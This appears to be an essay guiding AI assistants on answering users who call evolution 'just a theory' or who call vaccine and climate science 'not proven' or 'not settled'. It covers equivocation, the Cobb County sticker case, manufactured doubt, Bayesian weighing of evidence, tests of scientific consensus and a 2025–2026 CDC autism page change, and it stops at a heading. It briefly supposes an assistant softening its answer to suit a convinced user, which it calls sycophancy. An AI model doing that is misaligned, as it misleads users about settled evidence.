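# How an AI assistant should answer users who say established science is "just a theory"

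## What "just a theory" means and where the argument comes from

"Just a theory" is a common objection to established science, raised mostly against evolution. Similar objections come up in arguments about vaccines and climate change, where people usually say "not proven" or "not settled". AI assistants have to answer all of these, and to do it well they need to see what the objection gets right as well as where it fails. A user who has been reading about human origins might write, "You keep talking about evolution as if it were a fact. It's just a theory. Even scientists call it that."

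The message holds an argument, part of which the user leaves unspoken:

1. Evolution is a theory.
2. Theories are guesses.
3. So evolution is a guess.

Line 1 is true in the scientific sense of the word. Biologists call evolution a theory, and a *scientific theory* is an explanation of a body of observations. Line 2 is roughly true in the everyday sense, as when someone has a theory about who took the parcel. But if "theory" has its scientific sense in both lines, line 2 is false, because many explanations are much better than guesses. If it has its everyday sense in both, line 1 assumes what the user wanted to show. No single meaning makes both lines true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

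Philosophers call this an equivocation, an argument that seems to work only because a word changes meaning partway through. According to an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, Mike Pence equivocated this way in a speech when he was a congressman, before he became US vice president. Pence argued that ideas about human ancestry had changed, that evolution was therefore a theory, and that schools should be free to teach other theories alongside it.

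### The standard correction

The usual reply is to define "theory". The US National Academy of Sciences describes a theory as a comprehensive explanation "supported by a vast body of evidence". *"Theory" in Theory and Practice* (Branch and Mead, 2008) quotes with approval a school textbook, *Prentice Hall Biology*, that calls a theory a "well-tested explanation". If support is part of the definition, calling evolution a theory implies that it is well supported.

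The claim that scientists use "theory" only for well-tested explanations is partly wrong, and a user can easily find that out. Physicists speak of string theory, the proposal that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, although no experiment has confirmed it. Chemists once had a phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they dropped it when oxygen explained burning better. Darwin wrote of "my theory" when the fossil record still had huge gaps, as The Conversation points out. Even defenders of established science use the word for weak ideas. *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Oreskes and Conway (2010), describes one physicist's explanation of the ozone hole as "his own personal theory", meaning that almost nobody working on the subject shared it.

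A user who has heard of string theory can refute in one sentence the textbook definition of a theory as a well-supported explanation, and then has some reason to distrust the rest of the reply. The definition also can't settle whether evolution is a theory, because that depends on whether evolution is well supported, which is the point in dispute.

A more modest correction avoids both problems. A theory is an explanation, which may be good or bad. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares theories to maps, as Stephanie Keep reports in *Well Said! Carl Zimmer on Theories*, a post for the National Center for Science Education, a US group that defends the teaching of evolution. Calling something a map doesn't mean it is a hunch, but some maps are poor, and people find out which by travelling with them. On this account, calling evolution a theory doesn't indicate how likely it is to be true.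 This correction is less flattering to biology than the textbook version, but it is accurate and turns the conversation towards the evidence.

### Fact and theory

The user's message also treats "theory" and "fact" as opposites. The best-known answer comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Evolution as Fact and Theory*, Gould (1981) wrote that in everyday American speech a theory is an "imperfect fact", ranked below fact but above hypothesis and guess. He rejected this ranking and argued that facts are the world's data, while theories are the ideas that explain them. For example, apples still fell while Einstein's theory of gravitation was replacing Newton's.

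Evolution is both a fact and a theory. The fact is that living things descend with changes from earlier ones, and natural selection is the main part of the theory of how this happens. Darwin kept the two apart. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that he had had two separate aims: to show that species had not been separately created, and to show that natural selection had been the chief agent of change. Around 1980, biologists were arguing hard about how evolution happens. Some held that much genetic change spreads through populations at random. Gould and Niles Eldredge held that new species arise in geologically quick bursts separated by long quiet periods. Creationists then quoted Gould as admitting that the fossil record has no transitional forms, when he had actually claimed that such forms are generally lacking between species and abundant between larger groups. A user who has "heard that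 scientists disagree about evolution" may well have heard something true about how it works and taken it as a doubt about whether it happened.

Gould's distinction has its own weakness, because the essay uses "fact" both for the world's data and for any claim "confirmed to such a degree that it would be perverse to withhold provisional assent". As Gould says, biologists infer from fossils and living bodies that humans descended from apelike ancestors, so this is a fact only in the second sense. An assistant that answers "evolution is a fact" without saying which sense it means invites the complaint that "fact" has now changed its meaning. It does better to say that common descent is an inference so well confirmed that doubting it is no longer reasonable.

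### Whether explaining the word helps

The everyday sense of "theory" is common even among people trained in science. In *It's just a theory*, Williams (2013) asked 189 trainee science teachers at an English university to define "theory", "fact", "law" and "hypothesis" without looking anything up. Williams classed 29.1% of the definitions of "theory" as "unproven ideas" and only 24.9% as "an explanatory system of ideas". Among the biologists, 34.4% of the definitions were classed as "unproven ideas". These figures are rough. The trainees came from one course, Williams put each answer in the category that fit it best, and the printed examples of the "explanatory system" category include "an idea that has not been proven", which surely belongs under "unproven ideas". Still, if future science teachers so often define "theory" this way, a user's doing the same is not a sign of hostility to science.

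Branch and Mead, also on the staff of the National Center for Science Education, concluded that defining "theory" is not enough to correct the misconception, since textbooks had defined it for years and people still said "just a theory." They trace the phrase's persistence partly to a popular version of Francis Bacon's philosophy, in which real science collects facts and theories are provisional extras. They recommend constructivist teaching, in which students test and correct their own understanding of the word. In one lesson they recommend, by Judy Scotchmoor, students first say what they think "theory" means and then list as many scientific theories as they can. The teacher then holds up a card that reads "just a theory" and asks which of the theories it fits, such as plate tectonics or the kinetic theory of gases.

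Students are meant to conclude that the card fits none of the theories on the list. It would fit string theory fairly well if that were included, and a teacher could use this to show that string theory and plate tectonics differ in their evidence, which the shared word "theory" does not reveal. An assistant can borrow the exercise by asking whether the user would say the same of the germ theory of disease. The effect will probably be limited, because a single chat reply is shorter than even a brief classroom activity. Branch and Mead report no trial of the lesson, and they repeat a warning from Brian and Sandra Alters, who wrote a guide for teachers, that short classroom activities probably will not change the misconception.

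The Conversation goes further and advises against arguing over the word at all. It recommends answering that evolution is a theory, like gravity is a theory, then giving the evidence immediately and explaining what scientific theories are last. On this view, starting with the definition concedes that the choice of words bears on what happened to living things, and lets the opponent set the terms of the debate. This argument is about rhetoric and has no experiment behind it, but the advice is probably still the right default unless the user really is asking what the word means. A court case in Georgia offers some support for it.

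### From Bryan to Cobb County

The phrase has been used as a political argument for about a century. In the 1920s William Jennings Bryan, the former presidential candidate, lobbied Florida's legislators to ban teaching human evolution "as true". According to Branch and Mead, he did not object to a book that only mentioned it as a hypothesis. On 22 August 1980 Ronald Reagan, then running for president, told a crowd of more than 10,000 evangelical Christians in Dallas that evolution "is a scientific theory only" and that scientists no longer thought it as infallible as they once had. Reports of his wording vary slightly; this version is from Creation/Evolution Journal's *Reagan Favors Creationism in the Public Schools* (1980). Time's *"Scientific" creationists challenge the theory of evolution* says Reagan's remarks repeated, almost word for word, positions of the Moral Majority, a conservative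 religious movement, and its leader Jerry Falwell.

The fullest record of the phrase's effect in practice comes from Cobb County, outside Atlanta. In 2001 the school district began choosing new science textbooks as part of an effort to strengthen its teaching of evolution. Until then, some classes had used books with the evolution pages torn out. Marjorie Rogers, a parent who believed in a six-day creation, brought the school board a petition with about 2,300 names asking for a warning that evolution was a theory and not a fact. The board's lawyers drafted a sticker, and the board approved it unanimously in March 2002. Evolution was the only theory in the curriculum to get one. The sticker read, "Evolution is a theory, not a fact, regarding the origin of living things," and included an appeal to approach the material with an open mind.

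Five parents sued. One of them, Kathleen Chapman, told Education Week (2004) that evolution "is not a hunch. It's a fact". Her answer still ranks facts above theories, as on Gould's ladder, and only moves evolution higher. On 13 January 2005 Judge Clarence Cooper ordered the stickers out of the books. In his decision, *Selman v. Cobb County School District*, which the TalkOrigins Archive reproduces, he expressly took no position on whether evolution is a fact or a theory. He also accepted that the board members had sincere, secular reasons, including encouraging critical thinking and sparing the feelings of religious families. He ruled against the stickers because an informed observer would read them as official endorsement of a religious view. Part of his reasoning was that "theory" on the sticker played on the popular sense of the word and suggested a "hunch".

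Wes McCoy, a science teacher in the district, testified that students read the sticker as calling evolution "just" a theory, and that he had to spend much more time on the difference between facts and theories as a result. Cooper noted that such discussions leave less time for teaching evolution itself. One teacher's testimony is weak evidence, but it describes the same problem that The Conversation warns of.

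McCoy had offered the board another text, which called evolution "a scientific theory, or explanation" and asked for an open mind towards all scientific theories, but the board kept its own. Florida later adopted wording close to McCoy's. In 2008, at the urging of opponents of evolution, the state put "the scientific theory of" before mentions of evolution in its science standards. It did the same for plate tectonics, cell theory and atomic theory, and Branch and Mead judged that the change did no material harm. The label misleads when it singles out one theory, so an assistant can fairly ask a user who applies it only to evolution why they do so.

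The *Selman* ruling did not last as law. A federal appeals court sent the case back on 25 May 2006 because it wanted more information before deciding (Pew Research Center, *Federal Court Sends Back Georgia Evolution Sticker Case*, 2006). The two sides settled that December. The district had already removed the stickers from its 35,000 biology books, and in the settlement it promised not to order similar ones (ACLU, *Georgia School Board Drops Defense of Anti-Evolution Stickers*, 2006).

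### Doubt as a product

The "not proven" argument has a separate, more commercial history. In 1969 the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson considered how to use its advertising against the evidence on smoking. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* excerpts the company's proposal, which includes the line "Doubt is our product". The proposal's reasoning was that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Another industry memo, *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, describes the strategy as casting doubt on the health charge "without actually denying it". Decades later, Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) quoted the historian Robert Proctor, who said manufacturers were now defending themselves in court by saying that everyone had known smoking was harmful "but no one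 had proof".

An organised effort of this kind to make a well-supported finding look uncertain is *manufactured doubt*. Oreskes and Conway follow it from tobacco into other fields, partly through the careers of a few physicists. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a programme that handed out $45 million of R. J. Reynolds's money for biomedical research between 1979 and 1985. S. Fred Singer co-wrote a report, paid for by the Tobacco Institute, attacking the government's findings on second-hand smoke. The same two men later led the attack on Ben Santer, who had written the chapter on the causes of warming in a 1995 United Nations climate report, as Truthout's *Merchants of Doubt* extract relates. Singer also told Congress in September 1995 that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". A few weeks later three chemists won the Nobel Prize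 for explaining how ozone forms and breaks down. (*Scientific consensus* means agreement among nearly all researchers competent in a field on a given claim.)

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares five such campaigns, run by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, the think tank to which Seitz and Singer belonged. The researchers counted 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and influencing government. The comparison makes it plausible that these campaigns share methods, but it cannot show how common such campaigns are, because the researchers picked cases that were already notorious. It also relies partly on Oreskes and Conway's own book. Goldberg and Vandenberg add that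 honest people use some of the same tactics, so no single tactic proves deceit.

Bryan was contrasting hypothesis with fact, for religious reasons, more than forty years before the Brown & Williamson memo, so the tobacco industry did not invent the "just a theory" argument. An assistant that told a creationist user about cigarette companies would be giving the wrong history for that user's argument.

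### "Not proven" and "not settled"

Doubts about vaccines and climate change seldom depend on the word "theory", but they often have the same structure. The user's statement is true in one sense of a key word but would matter only in another.

| Subject | Usual wording | Reading on which it is true | Reading the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | "only a theory" | It is an explanation | It is a guess |
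| Vaccines | "not proven safe" | No study can rule out every conceivable harm | Good evidence of safety is missing |
| Climate | "not settled" | Researchers still debate many questions in the field | Whether humans are warming the planet is open |

Arguments over the word "proven" shift between two standards. Strict proof belongs to logic and mathematics, as Gould observed, and no claim about the physical world ever meets that standard. In *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, Camargo (2026) lists the demand for 100% certainty as a standard move of science denial, called "impossible expectations". Arguments over "settled" usually shift in scope, from some questions to all of them. A *settled question* is a factual question on which the evidence leaves no reasonable room for the opposite answer. A *contested question* is one on which informed people reasonably disagree, because the evidence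 is open or because their values differ. Climate science and vaccine policy both contain questions of each kind. In vaccine policy, for example, the safety of a given vaccine is a separate question from whether the state should require it.

People can also change their claim when someone answers it. Oreskes and Conway describe people retreating in stages on climate, saying first that there was no warming, then that the warming was natural, and then that it was man-made but harmless because people could adapt. The last claim is partly about costs and values, so a reply to the first won't address it. An assistant has to find out which claim the user is making now.

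### Who says it

Goldberg and Vandenberg distinguish people who manufacture doubt from people who spread it, knowingly or not. Most users who type one of these phrases probably belong to the second group. Many of them are repeating something they heard from a candidate or a relative, or read on a sticker in a schoolbook, and have never had a reason to examine it.

A worried parent is in a different position, because their doubts affect a decision about a particular child. The vaccine doubts Camargo lists include dangerous ingredients, too many injections too early, and the superiority of "natural" immunity. Camargo notes that pediatricians have lent support to the "too many, too soon" complaint by offering delayed schedules that no study justifies, so a parent who raises it may be quoting a doctor.

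A religious believer may resist evolution for reasons that have little to do with fossils. Betty Gray, a member of the Cobb County board, wanted the science classroom to be "safe enough for a youngster to express themselves". But believers can also accept evolution. Gould's essay opens with his friend Kirtley Mather, a leading figure in both science and American Christianity, who travelled to Tennessee in 1925 to testify for evolution at the trial of the schoolteacher John Scopes. Gould also thought that many people drawn to creationism were "troubled for the right reason", because they objected to dogmatic scientists and school curricula imposed from above, but had picked the wrong target.

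There are also committed campaigners, some of whom reach many people. Camargo cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that traced about two-thirds of the vaccine misinformation circulating in February and March 2021 to twelve people, all of whom profited from their activism. But Camargo stresses that intent is hard to establish, and that even the clearest cases required access to companies' internal documents. An assistant that has only one sentence from a stranger has no such evidence, and a campaigner may use exactly the same words as the parent.

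### Terms for the reply

Suppose the assistant answers the message about evolution by saying that some experts accept it, others favour a designer, and the user should weigh both. This is *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The assistant can avoid it with a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which describes how much evidence and expert agreement supports each position. If the assistant softens its answer because the user sounds convinced, it is showing *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to believe or want.

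A *topic rebuttal* answers a false claim with facts about its subject, as when an assistant replies with fossils and DNA. A *technique rebuttal* explains the misleading method of argument behind the claim, as when the assistant points out that "theory" changed its meaning between line 1 and line 2. *Inoculation*, or prebunking, gives people a warning and a weakened, refuted example of a misleading argument so that they can resist it when they meet it later. *Conversational receptiveness* is wording that shows one has considered the other person's view, whether or not one agrees. With this user, it could be as simple as first granting that scientists do call evolution a theory.

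## How to tell whether a scientific question is settled

An assistant must know what kind of question a user has raised before choosing between a weight-of-evidence statement and a neutral survey of views. Whether humans evolved from apes is settled, so a neutral survey would create false balance. But if the assistant gave a verdict on whether the state should require vaccination, it would be presenting its own values as science. Teachers face the same choice, and philosophers of education have proposed rules for making it.

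### A rule for teachers

In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Hand defended the *epistemic criterion*, which treats a question as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Disagreement alone isn't enough. If it were, the Holocaust would be controversial, because a few people deny that it happened. Under Hand's rule, a teacher should endorse an answer if it is the only reasonable one, which he calls teaching "directively". If several answers are reasonable, the teacher should present them and stay neutral. Millions of people reject evolution, but whether it counts as controversial under this rule depends on whether their reasons hold up, not on how many people reject it.

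The rule has critics. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, argue that learning to be rational has several dimensions, so a question's status alone can't determine how a teacher should handle it. They propose adding a category, "soft-directive" teaching. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps the criterion for what Tillson calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's key arguments for it. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. Hand reviewed the objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends the rule.

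Warnick and Smith's objection also applies to chatbots. Once an assistant has decided that a question is settled, it may assert the answer, but it still has to decide how much of the reasoning to show and how hard to press the point. Hand's rule is also hard to apply in practice, because a non-expert often can't tell whether a view goes against reason. Finding out requires looking at either the evidence or the people who have studied it.

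### How evidence adds up

A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and four independent lines of evidence are each 10 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.99%. If someone then finds an anomaly, a result five times more probable if the claim is false, the odds fall to 2,000 to 1, or 99.95%.

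A user who brings up a puzzling fossil may therefore be right that it counts against the theory but wrong about how much. In this example, it would take six independent anomalies of that strength to push the odds below even. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the claim could reason correctly from the same four lines of evidence and one anomaly and end up at only 2 to 1 in favour.

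These figures are invented, and scientists can rarely put exact ratios on real evidence. The ratios can be multiplied only if the lines of evidence are independent, meaning that whatever might make one misleading would not affect the others.

Suppose each of the four lines of evidence is certain to favour the claim if it is true, and has a 10% chance of favouring it if it is false. A favourable result from one line is then 10 times as likely if the claim is true, which is a ratio of 10. If the lines are independent, the chance that all four favour a false claim is 0.01%. But if all four use the same dating method, and there is a 5% chance that a fault in the method would make them all favour the claim whether or not it is true, that chance rises to just over 5%. The four lines together then have a ratio of about 20.

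| Relation between the four lines | Odds after four lines | Odds after the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| 1% chance of a shared fault | about 100 to 1 | about 20 to 1 |
| 5% chance of a shared fault | about 20 to 1 | about 4 to 1 |
| All four repeat a single result | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Forty more results from the same method would leave the odds at about 20 to 1, because a fault in that method would explain those too. A single result with a likelihood ratio of 10 from an unrelated method would raise the odds to 200 to 1. Agreement between fossils and DNA therefore strengthens the case for common descent, because the two kinds of evidence are unlikely to mislead in the same way.

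A risky prediction that comes true can have a large ratio by itself. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, uses the discovery of Neptune, whose position two astronomers calculated from Newton's theory. They were right to within one degree, which a guess anywhere on the 360-degree circle would achieve about once in 180 tries. One in 180 is therefore the chance of a hit if the assumptions they needed were false, so the prediction has a ratio of about 180, and the final odds still depend on the starting odds. Alai skips the starting odds and concludes that the assumptions had a probability of 1 − 1/180 of being true. He answers that scientists don't pick hypotheses at random, which is a good reason to start from better odds, but the calculation still needs starting odds.

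### When agreement among experts is evidence

Nobody can personally check all the evidence on climate or vaccines, and even specialists rely on colleagues for most of it. An assistant can summarise the main lines of evidence, but it also relies on researchers' conclusions, and researchers sometimes agree for bad reasons. Soviet biologists who didn't support Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked the Gulag. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they believed the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

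Both examples appear in the work of the philosopher Boaz Miller. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement supports a claim only when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Three conditions make that likely:

- **Social calibration.** The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really are agreeing on the same thing. Delegates to a 1994 UN population conference signed a common text, but left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings.
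- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Varied lines of evidence all seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that points elsewhere.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

Miller has an argument for the third condition, which may look political. If many kinds of study all showed second-hand smoke to be harmless, and you then learned that tobacco companies had paid for every one, the money would explain the agreement better than the facts would. In the terms of the worked example, the funding would be a shared fault.

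Miller treats all three conditions as matters of degree. If a consensus fails them, the claim may still be true and the evidence for it good, but the agreement adds nothing to that evidence.

Miller also denies that a consensus has to be unanimous. If 100 experts each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. The existence of a dissenting scientist is therefore very weak evidence against a consensus. For example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does.

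Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes a more definite test in *What is future-proof science?* (2022). He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. The test is only a sufficient condition, so a claim that falls short of 95% may still be true and lasting.

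The test applies to individual statements. Reviewers objected that "evolutionary biology" and "anthropogenic climate change" were poor examples of established fact. Vickers replied in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* that neither was on the book's list of 30 facts. The list contains narrower claims, such as that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago, or that carbon dioxide in the air in 2020 was at its highest for three million years. An assistant should be equally specific. The claim that humans are causing the present warming is true and much harder to attack than "climate science is settled", which a user can easily show is false.

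Finding out whether 95% of scientists agree is hard. Vickers and colleagues tried to measure agreement directly by asking scientists whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports 6,807 replies from 30 institutions in 12 countries, a response rate of 33.9%. That is high for such a survey, but about two-thirds of those invited did not reply, and their views may differ from those of the scientists who did. The wording of the question also matters. Coda Story describes an earlier pilot question about the colour of grass, which started an argument about whether colours exist outside the mind and produced almost no usable data.

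When there is no survey of specialists, Vickers suggests checking whether they still debate the claim at their conferences. If it is beyond reasonable doubt, they won't. In 2023 Vickers found GPT-4 good at naming the relevant conferences and journals, but thought it couldn't be used to judge how much debate went on there. An assistant that can search the literature may do better, though it should be careful about concluding from a few search results that there is no debate.

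Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, doubts that any single test can show whether a scientific question is settled. In the Harvard Gazette's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she named five things that make science trustworthy: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. In *Why Trust Science?*, she attributes the reliability of science to the social process by which researchers vet one another's claims, and treats consensus as a crucial sign that they have settled a matter. Some institutions deliberately build diversity into that process. In *Why Should We Trust Science?* (2019), she notes that the UN's climate panel looks for a mix of nations, races and genders in its writing teams, and that the US National Academy of Sciences picks reviewers with a range of viewpoints.

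Oreskes and Vickers disagree about how long scientific results last. Oreskes has called scientific truths "perishable". Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, finds it absurd to imagine people saying in fifty years that their ancestors used to believe smoking causes cancer. Vickers seems right about smoking, but an assistant doesn't need to take a side. It can judge from the present evidence that a question is settled without predicting what science will look like in 5,000 years.

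### The sceptic's best case

"Scientists have been wrong before" is a serious argument, which philosophers call the *pessimistic induction*. Past scientists were confident in theories that their successors rejected, and today's scientists are confident in much the same way, so we should expect their theories to be rejected too. In the eighteenth century, many researchers explained heat as an invisible fluid called caloric, and Laplace even used it to calculate the speed of sound in air. In 1903, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of new discoveries replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote", shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. The philosopher Kyle Stanford adds that there may always be a better theory that nobody has thought of yet.

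Scientists who dissent from a consensus are sometimes right. Many twentieth-century scientists fiercely opposed the idea of continental drift, which turned out to be correct. Stomach ulcers are an even better example for the sceptic. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Miller traces the error to several unrelated pressures that happened to favour the acid theory. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Standard physiology held that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to back a theory on which one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize. Experts have also overclaimed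 in public, as the geneticists did in 1956.

One reply is that later scientists usually replace deep theories about hidden causes and keep much of what those theories got right. Engineers still use Newton's equations for bridges and satellites, although Einstein's theory has superseded Newton's. Vickers similarly argues in *The Historical Challenge to Future-Proof Science* that the classic sceptical arguments are about things nobody can observe, while most established facts concern things people can observe, at least broadly speaking. Biologists may well revise their account of how smoking causes cancer, but that doesn't mean they might drop the claim that it does.

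Defenders of science also dispute how often scientific consensus has been wrong. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes says that in most of the cases where scientists went wrong, there was informed dissent at the time and no real consensus. Technology and Society's *Book Review* of Oreskes's book adds that every case in the book, including eugenics, had warning signs that people could have seen then.

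This second reply is weaker than it looks. Miller counts the acid theory of ulcers as a consensus, and we can no longer survey the stomach specialists of 1970 to find out whether 95% of them would have called it an established fact. Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics because its community consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and he says we may set the bar for diversity as high as we like. If the bar can be moved, the rule can easily keep a perfect record. Alai also argues that a good record so far would be a poor guide to the future if social pressure alone could produce 95% agreement, and Vickers doesn't fully explain why it couldn't.

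The dissenters' victories support sceptics less than they seem to. Marshall won by producing evidence, and geologists can now measure the movement of continents with GPS satellites. Anyone who cites these cases is relying on today's consensus about ulcers and continents to show that the earlier one was wrong. The cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about the many dissenters who were mistaken. Those who deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, are unlikely to be proved right.

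Much of the objection still holds. It gives people reason to be cautious about deep theories, young fields, small or uniform communities of experts, and committees that present a single view. In the worked example, it supports lower starting odds. But it lowers them for every scientific claim, including the claim that the Sun is a star, so it can't justify singling out evolution. Strong, varied evidence can also overcome low starting odds.

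An assistant can agree that scientists have been wrong before, even nearly all of them at once, and then ask the user what evidence there is that they are wrong about this claim.

### Sorting evolution, vaccines and climate

Each of the three subjects contains a settled claim, an open research question, and a question that evidence alone can't answer.

| Subject | Settled claim | Open research question | Value or policy question |
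|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago | How much genetic change spreads by chance, and how much by natural selection? | How should schools treat pupils whose families object to the subject on religious grounds? |
| Vaccines | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism | What does cause autism? | Should the state require vaccination for school entry? |
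| Climate | Human activity is causing the present warming | Exactly how much warming will a doubling of carbon dioxide bring? | How fast should countries cut emissions, and who should pay? |

Users often mix scientific claims with policy positions. Someone who writes "the climate isn't settled, so we shouldn't wreck the economy over it" combines a false claim about settled science with a policy position that many informed people hold. The assistant should correct the claim without arguing for or against the policy, though it can set out the considerations if the user wants them. An assistant can just as easily make the reverse mistake by saying "the science is clear that vaccination should be mandatory". This presents a judgement about liberty and public health as a scientific finding, and a user who notices will trust the rest of the answer less.

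Open questions can become settled, as the cause of ulcers did. But an open question in the third column doesn't reopen the settled ones in the second. Researchers can be unsure what causes autism and still have ruled out the MMR vaccine.

### When an official body departs from the evidence

For most health questions, an assistant can treat a national health agency's position as a fair summary of what researchers think. On 19 November 2025, this stopped working in the United States for the question of whether vaccines cause autism. Until then, the autism page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had said that studies had found no link. CNN's Koda reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the agency to change the page. The new text said the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based because studies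 had not ruled out a contribution from infant vaccines. Kennedy's department said the change reflected "gold standard" science.

Doctors, scientists and autism advocates objected at once. FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, answered that the revised page itself misled readers, since many rigorous studies had looked for a link and found none. The advocacy group Vaccinate Your Family, in *VYF's Statement on the Vaccines and Autism CDC Webpage*, accused the CDC of abandoning decades of science.

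The page changed again in July 2026, while the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee to lead the CDC. *Bill Cassidy backs Trump CDC nominee despite misgivings* (Etzel, 2026) reported that Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, would support Schwartz. A day later, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) noted that the revised text still described the old claim as not evidence-based. On 5 September 2026, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still carried the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" directly above a paragraph rejecting it. An asterisk on the heading led to a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

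Part of the CDC's argument is accurate, and an assistant should say so. The agency cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The claim "vaccines do not cause autism" covers many vaccines, and researchers have studied some much more directly than others. The evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine. The CDC still acknowledges that the major reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with "a high strength of evidence".

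The rest of the case is poor. "Not ruled out" sets the same impossible standard of proof as "not proven safe". The CDC notes that autism diagnoses rose as children received more vaccines and acknowledges that correlation doesn't prove causation, but it dismisses the MMR studies partly because they are observational and can't prove causation either. It also cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of developmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium, which include several of the infant vaccines in question, but counters that result with a few less favourable figures from the study's supplementary tables. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find some that look alarming by chance.

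Many parents find the timing more persuasive than any of this. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, doctors often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months, around the age of several key vaccinations. Parents would therefore often see signs of autism soon after a vaccination even if vaccines had nothing to do with it. The timing is about as probable whether or not vaccines cause autism, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the odds that they do.

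The change to the page is weak evidence about vaccines. An agency's statement is informative when the agency would have written something different if the facts were different. A minister with a long-standing view ordered this wording, and it would probably have appeared whatever the studies showed. The revision also came before the research meant to inform it, since the CDC promised to update the page with results from a new government study of autism's causes. In August 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link. By then the administration was carrying out an order on childhood vaccines from Trump, who had publicly blamed them for a rise in autism.

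The case against a link rests on studies by researchers in several countries, including large cohort studies, and on data such as Danish health records that US officials can't rewrite. The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and again found that the most rigorous studies don't support a causal link. A sceptical user could still turn the reasoning above on the old sentence, because the CDC now says that health agencies used it to prevent vaccine hesitancy. Perhaps they too would have written it whatever the studies showed. The 1956 radiation report shows that this suspicion isn't silly, but the case against a link never depended on the CDC's word.

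No published study appears to have measured whether the new page has changed what chatbots tell people. But an assistant that searches the web and ranks government sites highly may repeat the new text as the scientific view. One that relies on older training data may assure a parent that the CDC says vaccines don't cause autism, and the parent can open the page and find the opposite.

It is better to tell the parent directly about the disagreement. The assistant can say that the CDC changed its page in November 2025, that the change didn't follow any new finding of a link, and that the evidence on MMR in particular is strong and comes from many countries. If Kennedy's department publishes good evidence, the assistant should weigh it like any other, starting with whether outside researchers can reproduce it.

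## Why giving both sides can mislead, and what to give instead

If an assistant gives dissenters half of its reply on a settled question, it can mislead the reader even when the reply seems fair and every sentence in it is true. A few scientists do doubt that humans are warming the planet, for example, but a reader who sees one expert on each side tends to conclude that experts in general are split.

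### Balance in the newspapers

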